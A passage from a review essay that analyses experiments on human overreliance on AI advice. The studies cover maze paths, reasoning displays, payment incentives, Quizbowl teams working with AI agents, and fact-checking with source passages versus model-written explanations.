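| Large maze, 1 cent for a right answer | 0.8 | −9.1 | −2.0 |

On the large maze with the 50-cent reward, people do best by accepting the advice unless they are shown a path, which makes checking the better choice. The path therefore prevents overreliance. On the small maze, people do better by solving the maze themselves than by accepting the advice, even without a path, so there is little overreliance to prevent. With a reward of 1 cent, checking isn't worth the effort.

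Vasconcelos and colleagues explain earlier failures the same way. They suggest that in Bansal's experiment, the reviews were easy to judge unaided and the arguments about the logic questions were hard to follow, so neither kind of explanation saved much work.

### Drawn paths, written directions and marked errors

Participants recruited online practised first alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. During the test they got no feedback and weren't told how accurate the AI was. The simulated AI was right on exactly 80 percent of the mazes. In pilot studies, people working alone had been right 83.5 percent of the time across all maze sizes, so it wasn't obvious whether participants would do better to follow the AI or their own judgment.

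The main outcome was overreliance, and the table shows how much higher it was in the first condition named than in the second.

| Comparison | Maze size | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation and drawn path | 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| No explanation and drawn path | 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| No explanation and drawn path | 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
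| Written directions and drawn path | 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written directions and drawn path | 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| Bonus of 1 cent and bonus of 50 cents | 50 × 50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

The coefficients are on a log-odds scale. The paper does not name the scale, but some of its intervals extend above 150, and a difference between two percentages cannot exceed 100. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion are the share accepted divided by the share rejected, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1.74 means that the odds were about 5.7 times as high without a path as with one. For example, an acceptance rate of 80 percent without a path would imply 41 percent with one, and a rate of 50 percent would imply 15 percent.

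In the largest mazes, the drawn path clearly reduced overreliance, and the fourth study found this again with new participants. In the smallest mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted no difference and count the prediction as confirmed, but the interval is wide. The odds of overreliance without a path could have been anywhere from a fifth to nearly nine times the odds with one. In the medium mazes, they predicted a reduction but did not detect one, although the estimate was in the predicted direction. The evidence that a path helps in large mazes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps more there than in smaller ones.

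The second study replaced the drawn path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which the reader had to trace on the maze one step at a time. The directions contained the same evidence as the line but took more work to use. In an exploratory comparison, people with written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation, in mazes of every size. An explanation that allows a check in principle can thus be useless if the check is laborious. The result also counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people more trusting. This evidence is weaker because the researchers recruited the written-directions group later and compared it with people from the first study, instead of assigning people to explanations at random.

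The third study, which was exploratory, made mistakes easier to see. For 16 people, the drawn path stopped at the point where it would have crossed a wall. For another 15, the path continued beyond the wall but turned blue. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong suggestion, so overreliance fell to 0 percent.

Each of those 15 people saw only three wrong suggestions. Even if 18 percent of people would sometimes accept one, a group of 15 would have about a 5 percent chance of including no such person. The colour also left people much less to check. A program that can detect where a path crosses a wall could withdraw the suggestion without relying on a person to notice the blue line. The condition shows that people act on an error once someone has marked it, which is a weaker finding than showing that they can be brought to look for errors themselves.

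### Putting a price on an explanation

In the fourth study, 114 people each solved half of the large mazes for 1 cent per right answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

The fifth study measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, which paid 100 credits, and a maze with a suggestion and an explanation, which at first paid 50. The offer for the explained maze rose each time they turned it down and was supposed to fall each time they chose it. The measure was the gap between 100 credits and the final offer after five choices.

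People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path in a medium maze than in a small one. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn path than for written directions, a difference of roughly 2 cents. These differences match the cost-benefit account, but the credits people gave up reflect more than saved effort. Participants earned credits only for right answers, so an explanation that improved their chances was worth money even if they did not mind the work. Someone who would be right 70 percent of the time without the path and 95 percent with it could accept 74 credits instead of 100 and expect to earn just as much.

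The exact amounts are also somewhat uncertain, because the formula printed in the paper does not match the description in the text. Under the formula, if a person chose the explanation twice in a row, the offer would drop from 50 to 25 credits and then rise to 37.5.

### Whether the maze teams beat both their members

In an exploratory analysis of the first study, Vasconcelos and colleagues also looked at accuracy, because a team can accept fewer wrong suggestions without doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In the largest mazes, people with a drawn path were more accurate than people with only the suggestion.

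Both groups in that comparison had the AI. No group worked through the test mazes unaided, and the paper charts accuracy without giving the values. The only figure for people working alone is 83.5 percent, which comes from the pilots and pools all three maze sizes. They probably scored lower on the largest mazes.

Suppose the teams had accepted 97 percent of the AI's right suggestions. By a rough calculation, they would have beaten the 83.5 percent figure by finding the true exit in about 30 percent of the mazes where the AI was wrong, and the AI's own 80 percent by finding it in about 12 percent. Neither would be hard for people who can see that a path runs through a wall, so complementary performance is plausible. But the published figures do not establish it, although Fok and Weld count the maze study among the five clear successes in their table.

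### Interactive displays of a model's reasoning

A language model's step-by-step solution is more like the written directions than the drawn path, because the reader has to keep track of every quantity while reading a block of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better layout makes mistakes easier to find. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates at two American universities, who each reviewed ten solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

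One group read the reasoning as ordinary text. The other three saw the same reasoning in an interactive form, with a summary of the problem beside it and each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared. One display showed the text a step at a time, another showed the reasoning as lines of simple code, and the third showed it as a graph with arrows connecting each result to the numbers used to calculate it.

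| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Located the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, and did not differ significantly from one another. No two displays differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test result for both accuracy measures and for time, which is probably a mistake, but the pairwise comparisons do not depend on it.

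The second column is hard to interpret because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than any group. The third column is more informative because the solutions had four to seven steps, so a student could rarely name the faulty step by luck. But the experiment can't show which feature helped, since each interactive display changed several things at once.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether students could find a faulty step, which does not establish complementary performance. They did not ask students for the right answer, and no group solved the problems without the AI. Undergraduates can presumably do grade-school arithmetic, so they might have done very well alone. The researchers also deliberately made nine in ten of the AI's solutions wrong. In ordinary use most solutions would be right, and a display that helped people find errors could still hurt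 the team's performance if it led them to doubt sound steps. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about that risk.

Another way to save effort is to show people which answers most need checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. When the display showed uncertainty about individual relations within an answer, people clicked on links for 11.8 percent of right answers and 20.4 percent of wrong ones, and they also searched the web more often when the answer was wrong. When it showed uncertainty about the answer as a whole, people likewise reported searching the internet more often for wrong answers. There was no significant difference in checking between right and wrong answers when the display marked uncertainty for each word fragment or showed none at all. People can therefore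 direct their checking towards wrong answers if the AI's uncertainty is a fair guide to its mistakes.

### Paying people to be right

In the mazes, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found no such effect in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where people judged whether a chatbot's sentences were accurate. Some participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their judgments right. The results are for the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident.

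Among people working without the fact-checker, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent on the sentences the fact-checker had misjudged. But people who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided people with the same bonus.

The cost-benefit account can explain both results after the fact. A bonus for a whole session gives less reason to check any one sentence than 50 cents gives to check one maze. Checking a sentence also takes longer than following a line, and may not show whether the sentence is correct. But the account does not specify in advance how large a reward must be to outweigh a given amount of effort, so it is hard to refute with a single null result.

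Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants short reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In one experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for people without payment or feedback. When it was right, they accepted its answer slightly more often, 92.2 percent of the time compared with 87.6. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chatbot. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment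 cannot show which mattered.

The study allows a rough test of complementary performance because every participant also answered one problem without the chatbot, and the published averages imply that the chatbot was right on half of the problems.

| | Person alone | Chatbot alone | Person with access to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 50% | 49.6% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 50% | 63.3% |

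People with the chatbot did not outperform both people alone and the chatbot alone in either condition. Payment and feedback improved their checking, but their accuracy rose by only 13.7 percentage points. The accuracy of people working alone rose by 21.8 points, which gave the team a higher score to beat.

Another of the experiments made checking harder by limiting people to 30 seconds per problem. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 6.2 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the limit. The limit lowered accuracy by a similar amount on problems that people solved alone, so it made all careful thinking harder, including checking.

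Money can also change how people treat advice they can hardly check. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

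In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the advice, those with money at stake asked for it on an average of 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 for those without. Across all three experiments, having money at stake raised the share of right answers among people with AI advice from 7–11 percent to 14–17 percent. People without the AI were right 27 to 33 percent of the time in the first two of these experiments, so the stakes only partly undid the harm from the advice.

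The participants probably improved by trusting their own memory more, since a wrong answer about a uniform looks much like a right one. The 50-cent bonus in the maze study could also have reduced overreliance without more checking, because overreliance falls both when people check the AI more and when they give up on it and solve the maze themselves.

### From mazes to other decisions

In the first and fourth maze studies, people with and without a drawn path solved the same kind of maze with equally accurate AI suggestions, so the path probably caused the difference in overreliance. The comparison with written directions suggests that the path mattered because it saved effort, since both explanations described the same route.

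It is less clear whether people weighed the effort of checking against its benefits. They might notice a path running through a wall without having decided to check it. If that is how the path works, a bonus should make little difference to people shown a path. The fourth study could have tested this, because half of its participants saw a path and all of them worked for both bonuses, but the published analysis estimates one bonus effect for all participants. Participants in the first three studies earned a flat $4 regardless of accuracy, so any checking they did must have had some other reward, and some of them said they enjoyed the mazes.

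Advice about mazes is unusually easy to check because following a path takes no special knowledge, nothing depends on chance, and every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A language model, by contrast, can give a wrong answer with reasons that contain no obvious flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and report that small changes to the screen, such as a progress bar or a name for the AI, affected the results in their pilots.

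In two earlier studies, the researchers had tried a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage. The effects did not appear large, and the researchers stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants. They think the task was too easy, because many people said they had skimmed the text for the relevant words, even when it ran to five paragraphs. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which an explanation helps only if it saves real work. But the main evidence for the account comes from a task the researchers chose after another had failed to show the effect.

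At work, people may have even less time to check than these participants did. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. People at work also see what their colleagues do. In a computer simulation, *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found that making checking easier did not by itself prevent overreliance from spreading through a group, because the simulated people still copied others who used the AI's answers unchecked. Making checks visible to others, or weakening the influence of unchecked use, did prevent it in the settings tested.

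## Experiments with quiz and encyclopedia questions

Like the mazes, factual questions can have answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm. Someone who cannot name the essay Henry David Thoreau wrote after refusing to pay a poll tax may recognise "Civil Disobedience" when an AI suggests it. Someone who has never heard of the essay can confirm the answer from a trusted passage, as with Einstein's birthplace. Fok and Weld count two older studies of factual questions among their five clear successes, but neither study shows a team outperforming both its members.

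### Quiz players with a search engine

In Quizbowl, a trivia game popular with students, the clues to each question run from obscure to easy, and players can interrupt ("buzz") as soon as they think they know the answer. Players earn ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong interruption. An average player buzzes after 65 percent of the question and is right 60 percent of the time, according to figures quoted in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024).

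In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) gave quiz players an AI teammate that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match to the clues so far. The question appeared one word at a time, the AI updated its guesses every four words, and the player decided when to buzz and what to answer. The screen could show the AI's ten best guesses with scores, snippets of text supporting its top guess, and highlighting on the words in the question that matched those snippets. The researchers switched each aid on or off at random, which gave eight combinations, including one with no aids.

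Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts, who competed against one another, and 600 from 30 novices, who played alone. The questions came from a new set of 160. The paper reports regression coefficients, which estimate how much each aid helped after allowing for the player's skill and the question's difficulty, but it doesn't give the accuracy for each combination of aids. The supporting text helped novices most, and the highlighting helped experts most. With the aids, novices buzzed about as early as experts but were less accurate, so they conclude that novices trusted the AI too much.

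On the question about Thoreau's essay, three experts who saw the supporting text answered correctly before half of the question had appeared, while no expert without the text did so before 72 percent had appeared. On another question, three experts rejected the AI's correct answer, Copernicus. The supporting text mentioned that he had not written the preface to his book, and the word "not" may have confused them.

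Feng and Boyd-Graber do not report how accurate the AI was alone, so their results cannot show complementary performance. They say only that similar systems had beaten top players. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, cited this remark when they listed the study among those without complementary performance, but Fok and Weld's later table lists it among those with it. Feng and Boyd-Graber also did not measure whether players read the supporting text.

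### Hearing the evidence and reading it

González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, used an AI that searched Wikipedia for answers to questions people had typed into Google. They recruited 525 people online, 75 for each of seven conditions. Each person accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. People earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and rejecting an answer did not affect their pay.

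| Given with the answer | Judged correctly, spoken | Judged correctly, on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and a sentence from Wikipedia | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a paragraph from Wikipedia | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Confidence and a one-sentence summary | 71.3% | not tested |

Hearing a sentence of evidence helped significantly more than hearing the confidence score alone, an advantage that the explanations in Bansal's experiment did not have. González and colleagues explain the difference much as Fok and Weld do, by saying that one good passage can settle a factual question but not the sentiment of a review. In an earlier version of the paper, González and colleagues (2020) add that the passage gives people new information, while highlights in a review only mark text they can already see.

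The same paragraph worked much better on screen than read aloud. Readers can go back to the relevant phrase instead of having to remember 30 to 40 seconds of speech. This fits the maze experiment with written directions, where evidence that took more work to use helped little. The benefit of the on-screen evidence is harder to judge because no group saw the confidence score alone on screen.

Many people still failed to use the evidence. They accepted 30 percent of wrong answers when they could read the paragraph, compared with 40 percent when they heard only the confidence score. In one case, the AI answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams. The sentence it quoted gave 30 as the total for two leagues, "with 15 teams in each league", but many people accepted the wrong answer. In another, the AI named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and cited a sentence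 about his life that never mentioned adoption. Judging answers might be even harder in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed questions where the AI was right but its passage did not support the answer.

Participants never answered a question themselves, so the study has no score for people alone. They judged the answers more accurately than someone who accepted all of them would have, but rejecting an answer left them with no answer. People who read the paragraph accepted about 85 percent of right answers, as calculated from the published rates. They therefore had right answers to about 43 percent of the questions and wrong answers to 15 percent, while the AI alone got 50 percent right and 50 percent wrong. This is valuable when a wrong answer is worse than none, but it is not complementary performance in the usual sense of more right answers.

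### Quiz teams with two AIs

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, report the scores that the older studies lack. They held two Quizbowl tournaments with 24 matches, 23 experienced players in nine teams, and 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are weak by late-2026 standards. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent. Each team picked two agents, knowing them only by nickname, and could switch agents as it learned how well they played.

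On the opening questions, called toss-ups, an AI could buzz and answer on its own. Teams could mute it for the rest of the game, so they had to decide whether to delegate to it before seeing its answers. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

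Gor and colleagues recorded 387 toss-up responses, which they count as delegation decisions, and about 150 decisions to mute. They estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and that these teams achieved 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Teams muted later than the ideal moment 73 percent of the time. The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly if the AI had not answered. Muting is also compared only with leaving the AIs on, so the estimates do not show that the teams did better than the players would have done alone.

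A team that answered a toss-up correctly earned a three-part bonus question. For each part, the players agreed on a first answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

| Bonus questions | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
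| At least one of the two AIs | 77.5% |
| The players or at least one AI | 80.5% |
| Final answer | 81.4% |

This is complementary performance. At least one of the two AIs was right in 77.5 percent of cases, so neither alone could have scored higher than that. The players earned nothing for their first answers and may not have tried their hardest, but they would have had to be right nearly twice as often to match the team. The result is less impressive compared with the best of the 16 agents, which was right about 80 percent of the time.

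Teams' final answers were right on slightly more questions than had a right answer among those proposed beforehand, so teams sometimes found a right answer that nobody had proposed. An AI might have mentioned it in an explanation, for instance. Differences in marking may also have contributed, since Gor and colleagues say in their preprint that they graded the AIs' answers automatically.

According to the published paper, players missed correct suggestions in 3.7 percent of opportunities and followed misleading ones in 1.5 percent. The first rate is probably too low. One of the paper's charts has misplaced decimal points, but its counts imply 36 misses in 514 opportunities, or 7.0 percent. The corresponding rate for misleading suggestions is 1.4 percent, or 9 cases in 641. Misses include only cases where players kept their own wrong answer, not cases where they switched to the wrong AI's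 answer.

In the same counts, players were much more likely to keep a wrong answer when one of the AIs agreed with it. When both AIs agreed on a different answer, the players kept their wrong one in only 2 of 200 cases. When no two answers matched, they kept it in 15 of 284. But when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the players and the other was right, they kept it in 18 of 25, or 72 percent. The paper's text gives this rate as 60.7 percent and the preprint as 64.5 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the effect is large in every version. A second supporter similarly helps a correct answer win in human groups.

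### What produced the gain

Deciding when to delegate cannot explain the result on the bonus questions, because muted AIs still gave suggestions there. Picking better AIs before the game may have helped, but even a perfect choice between a team's two AIs on every question would have reached only 77.5 percent.

Differences in knowledge explain much more. In 37.9 percent of all cases, the players' first answer was wrong and at least one AI was right. The players were right and both AIs wrong in only 3.0 percent of cases, compared with the expected 9.6 percent or so if the players' errors had been independent of the AIs'. The players and the AIs therefore often failed on the same questions, even though the question writers had tried to write questions where each side's strengths would cover the other's weaknesses. About 45 percent of the bonus questions were clearly harder for people, and only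 11 percent for the AIs.

By calculation from the published scores, exactly one of the two AIs was right in 36.6 percent of cases, so much of the team's lead over a single AI depended on choosing well between them. A majority vote among the team's first answer and the two AIs' answers, with an AI picked at random when all three differed, would have been right about 64 percent of the time, by a rough calculation from the chart's counts. The actual teams did 17 percentage points better, so the players must have judged the answers themselves or known which AI to trust.

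One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams and noted the reasons they gave for their choices. The preprint covers 682 revised answers where the team had a real choice and at least one of the available answers was right. In 375 of these, the team adopted an answer both AIs agreed on. The table shows the other 307, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Main reason for the choice | Cases | Final answer right |
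|---|---|---|
| Players' own knowledge | 231 | 91% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| An AI's confidence score | 11 | 55% |

Gor and colleagues conclude that the AIs' stated confidence was about as reliable as chance when the two sides disagreed. The evidence is thin, because the preprint's figure is based on 6 right answers in the 11 cases where players relied on confidence. It does not show how well the confidence scores would have worked across all disagreements.

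The largest category, the players' own knowledge, can include cases where players checked the AI's answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. An AI answered "carbon" with 93 percent confidence, but anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can work out that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. Other players may have found one of two names more familiar. The coding does not separate these cases. If most of the cases in this category were checks, they support the claim that checking makes teams better, but not the narrower claim that explanations cause the improvement, because players cited an explanation in only 30 of the 307 cases.

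Explanations may have influenced players more than they said. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12 percent increase in appropriate switching. One team adopted an AI's correct answer because it trusted that AI's "citation more", although the other AI was more confident and agreed with the players. But in 90 choices between two explanations, players tended to prefer the one with quotation marks or wording similar to the question, and these features were poor predictors of whether the answer was right.

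Players may also have learned which AI to trust. When the AIs disagreed, the share of times players picked the right answer rose from 27.1 to 87.5 percent over the tournament, which Gor and colleagues attribute to learning. But the question themes and the choice of AIs changed between rounds, so later decisions may have been easier.

An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by randomly giving teams the AIs' answers alone, with explanations, or with source passages. If players rely on the explanations to check answers, the gain should shrink when they see answers alone. If they recognise right answers from memory, experts should still gain without explanations, but novices should gain much less. Giving the AIs new nicknames on every question would prevent players from relying on reputation. Paying players for their first answers would give a fairer measure of what they know that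 the AIs do not.

Other researchers can test some of this without running a new tournament. Gor and colleagues have released the answers, confidence scores and explanations, so researchers can calculate how often the more confident AI was right across all the disagreements.

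## Experiments comparing source passages with explanations written by a model

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways an AI can help a person check a claim. One claim in the experiment was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. An AI can say that the claim is true and explain that Voyager 2, which flew past in 1989, is the only spacecraft to have visited and that Neptune has 14 known moons. Or it can find Wikipedia passages about Neptune for the person to read.

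A reader who doubts the model's verdict has just as much cause to doubt the number of moons given in its explanation, because the same model supplied both. A reader given the passages can rely on Wikipedia instead. When the researchers asked the model, ChatGPT, to argue that the claim was false, it offered proposals for future missions as proof that other spacecraft had already been there. It also treated 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". This explanation cited Wikipedia, as the first one had. Most readers would notice that 14 is more than 13, but an invented date or name would be much harder to spot.

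Many explanations mix statements the reader can check, such as a sum or a quotation, with statements the reader can only take on trust. A quotation is evidence only if it is accurate and supports the verdict. But participants commonly told Si and colleagues that quotations made ChatGPT's explanations convincing, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

A fluent explanation can make people less likely to check an answer because it makes the answer feel complete. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a chatbot's answers to factual questions. After a wrong answer with no support, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65 percent of the time. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, this fell to 28 percent. People rated the justification for explained answers at an average of 5.5 on a seven-point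 scale, whether the answer was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack time or knowledge judge an explanation by surface features such as fluency, which is very common in language models' writing.

Some readers also assume the model's reasons describe how it found its answer. Nine of the 16 people in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues saw ChatGPT's explanations more or less this way. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful to the model's reasoning. A reader who believes the model worked through each step may see no need to repeat the work.

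### What happens when the AI is wrong

Si and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 10 true and 10 false claims from a game in which players write claims about Wikipedia articles to fool one another. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw, respectively, ten passages found by a search program, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and the passages together with the verdict and explanation. ChatGPT based its responses on the same ten passages, and its verdicts were right 78 percent of the time.

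| Shown with the claim | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are averages of the columns to their right, weighted by ChatGPT's accuracy.

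People who read ChatGPT's explanation were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they agreed with it 65 percent of the time and were less accurate than people with no help.

The passages did not help people catch many of these errors either. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people with passages were right 54 percent of the time, hardly more often than people who saw only the claim. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80 to 68 percent when the search missed a sentence needed to settle the claim. By calculation, the passages were incomplete for about 27 percent of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, where people most needed them, compared with 16 percent of those it got right.

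The comparison also changes two things at once, because people who saw only the passages saw neither ChatGPT's explanation nor its verdict. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the overreliance came from the explanation and how much from being told "true" or "false".

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing everyone the AI's answer and varying only the supporting material. Their 162 participants judged 15 answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what threatened the species. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta, Canada.

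One group had the full article, another had three passages that a search program matched to the answer, and the third had an explanation from a language model. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| Supporting material | Judged the answer correctly | Seconds per answer | Accepted right answers | Caught wrong answers |
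|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 45.8 | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 33.0 | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 25.4 | 98% | 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, but error detection differed greatly. People with the explanation accepted nearly every right answer but missed about six in ten wrong ones, significantly more than either of the other groups. They also rated the AI that had produced the answers as more trustworthy, although the three groups trusted their supporting material about equally.

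The researchers' prompt for the explanations probably made this result worse. They told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was right or wrong. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants therefore expected an independent check and mostly got an argument for the answer. The model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. The 40 percent figure is therefore evidence about explanations from a model told to justify the answer. A model asked to look for mistakes might have helped people catch many more.

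For short answers, such as a location, accuracy did not differ between the groups. But for lists and summaries, such as an article's main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. People with passages accepted fewer of these longer answers than either of the other groups, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain everything they needed.

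These results describe people who looked at the supporting material. Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's responses on an article if the participant had not opened the full article or had opened the other kinds of material for fewer than four of the five answers.

### Arguments for both sides, and both aids together

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people both sides instead of a one-sided explanation made them less accurate overall. It raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent where ChatGPT's single verdict had been wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent where the verdict had been right, which was the more common case.

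Participants' comments suggest why. In 42 percent of cases they chose the side that seemed more convincing, and in 27 percent they noticed that both sides supported the same answer. Looking for such agreement is a limited way to check the answer, because ChatGPT sometimes could not argue for the false side without supporting the true one.

The first method can fail when the arguments for and against a claim disagree about a fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for games won. ChatGPT ranked him third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it, citing Wikipedia both times. Fifth is correct, but a reader who does not know this has to look it up.

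Showing people the passages together with the verdict and explanation did not clearly help either. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently still read the passages. They were more accurate than people who had only the passages when ChatGPT was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their overall accuracy was about four points higher by the calculation above, which could easily be chance with 16 people in each group. Si and colleagues conclude that the explanation added nothing to the passages, but the data also fit a small benefit or a small harm.

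### Links that most people do not open

A chatbot usually gives its sources as links, so the reader has to open a page and find the relevant sentence. Kim and colleagues tested links and explanations separately and together. Each of their 308 participants answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The chatbot, which they invented for the experiment, answered half of the questions correctly.

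| Shown with the chatbot's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and three links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With links alone, people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was not clearly higher than the chatbot's 50 percent.

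One reason is that people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 opened at least one every time. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not open any. The links were real, relevant and usually accurate, so the remaining errors probably came from difficulty finding and using the evidence, or from reluctance to abandon the chatbot's answer.

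Links seemed to help a little even when nobody opened them. On questions the chatbot got wrong, people were right 19.5 percent of the time without links and 24 percent of the time with links they didn't open. By a rough calculation, cases with unopened links account for a little under half of the links' total benefit. Since people didn't read the sources in these cases, the gain may come from recognising a web address or from being more cautious.

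In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that labels showing sources or confidence slightly changed how people perceived a chatbot. The effects disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. The experiment did not measure whether the labels changed people's decisions.

People open more sources when someone is watching. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they checked sources in 64 percent of the cases where it gave any. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each square after it held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then found the mistake by checking the sources. Physicians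 who see citations and people using chatbots at home can also catch errors this way, but only if they open the sources.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

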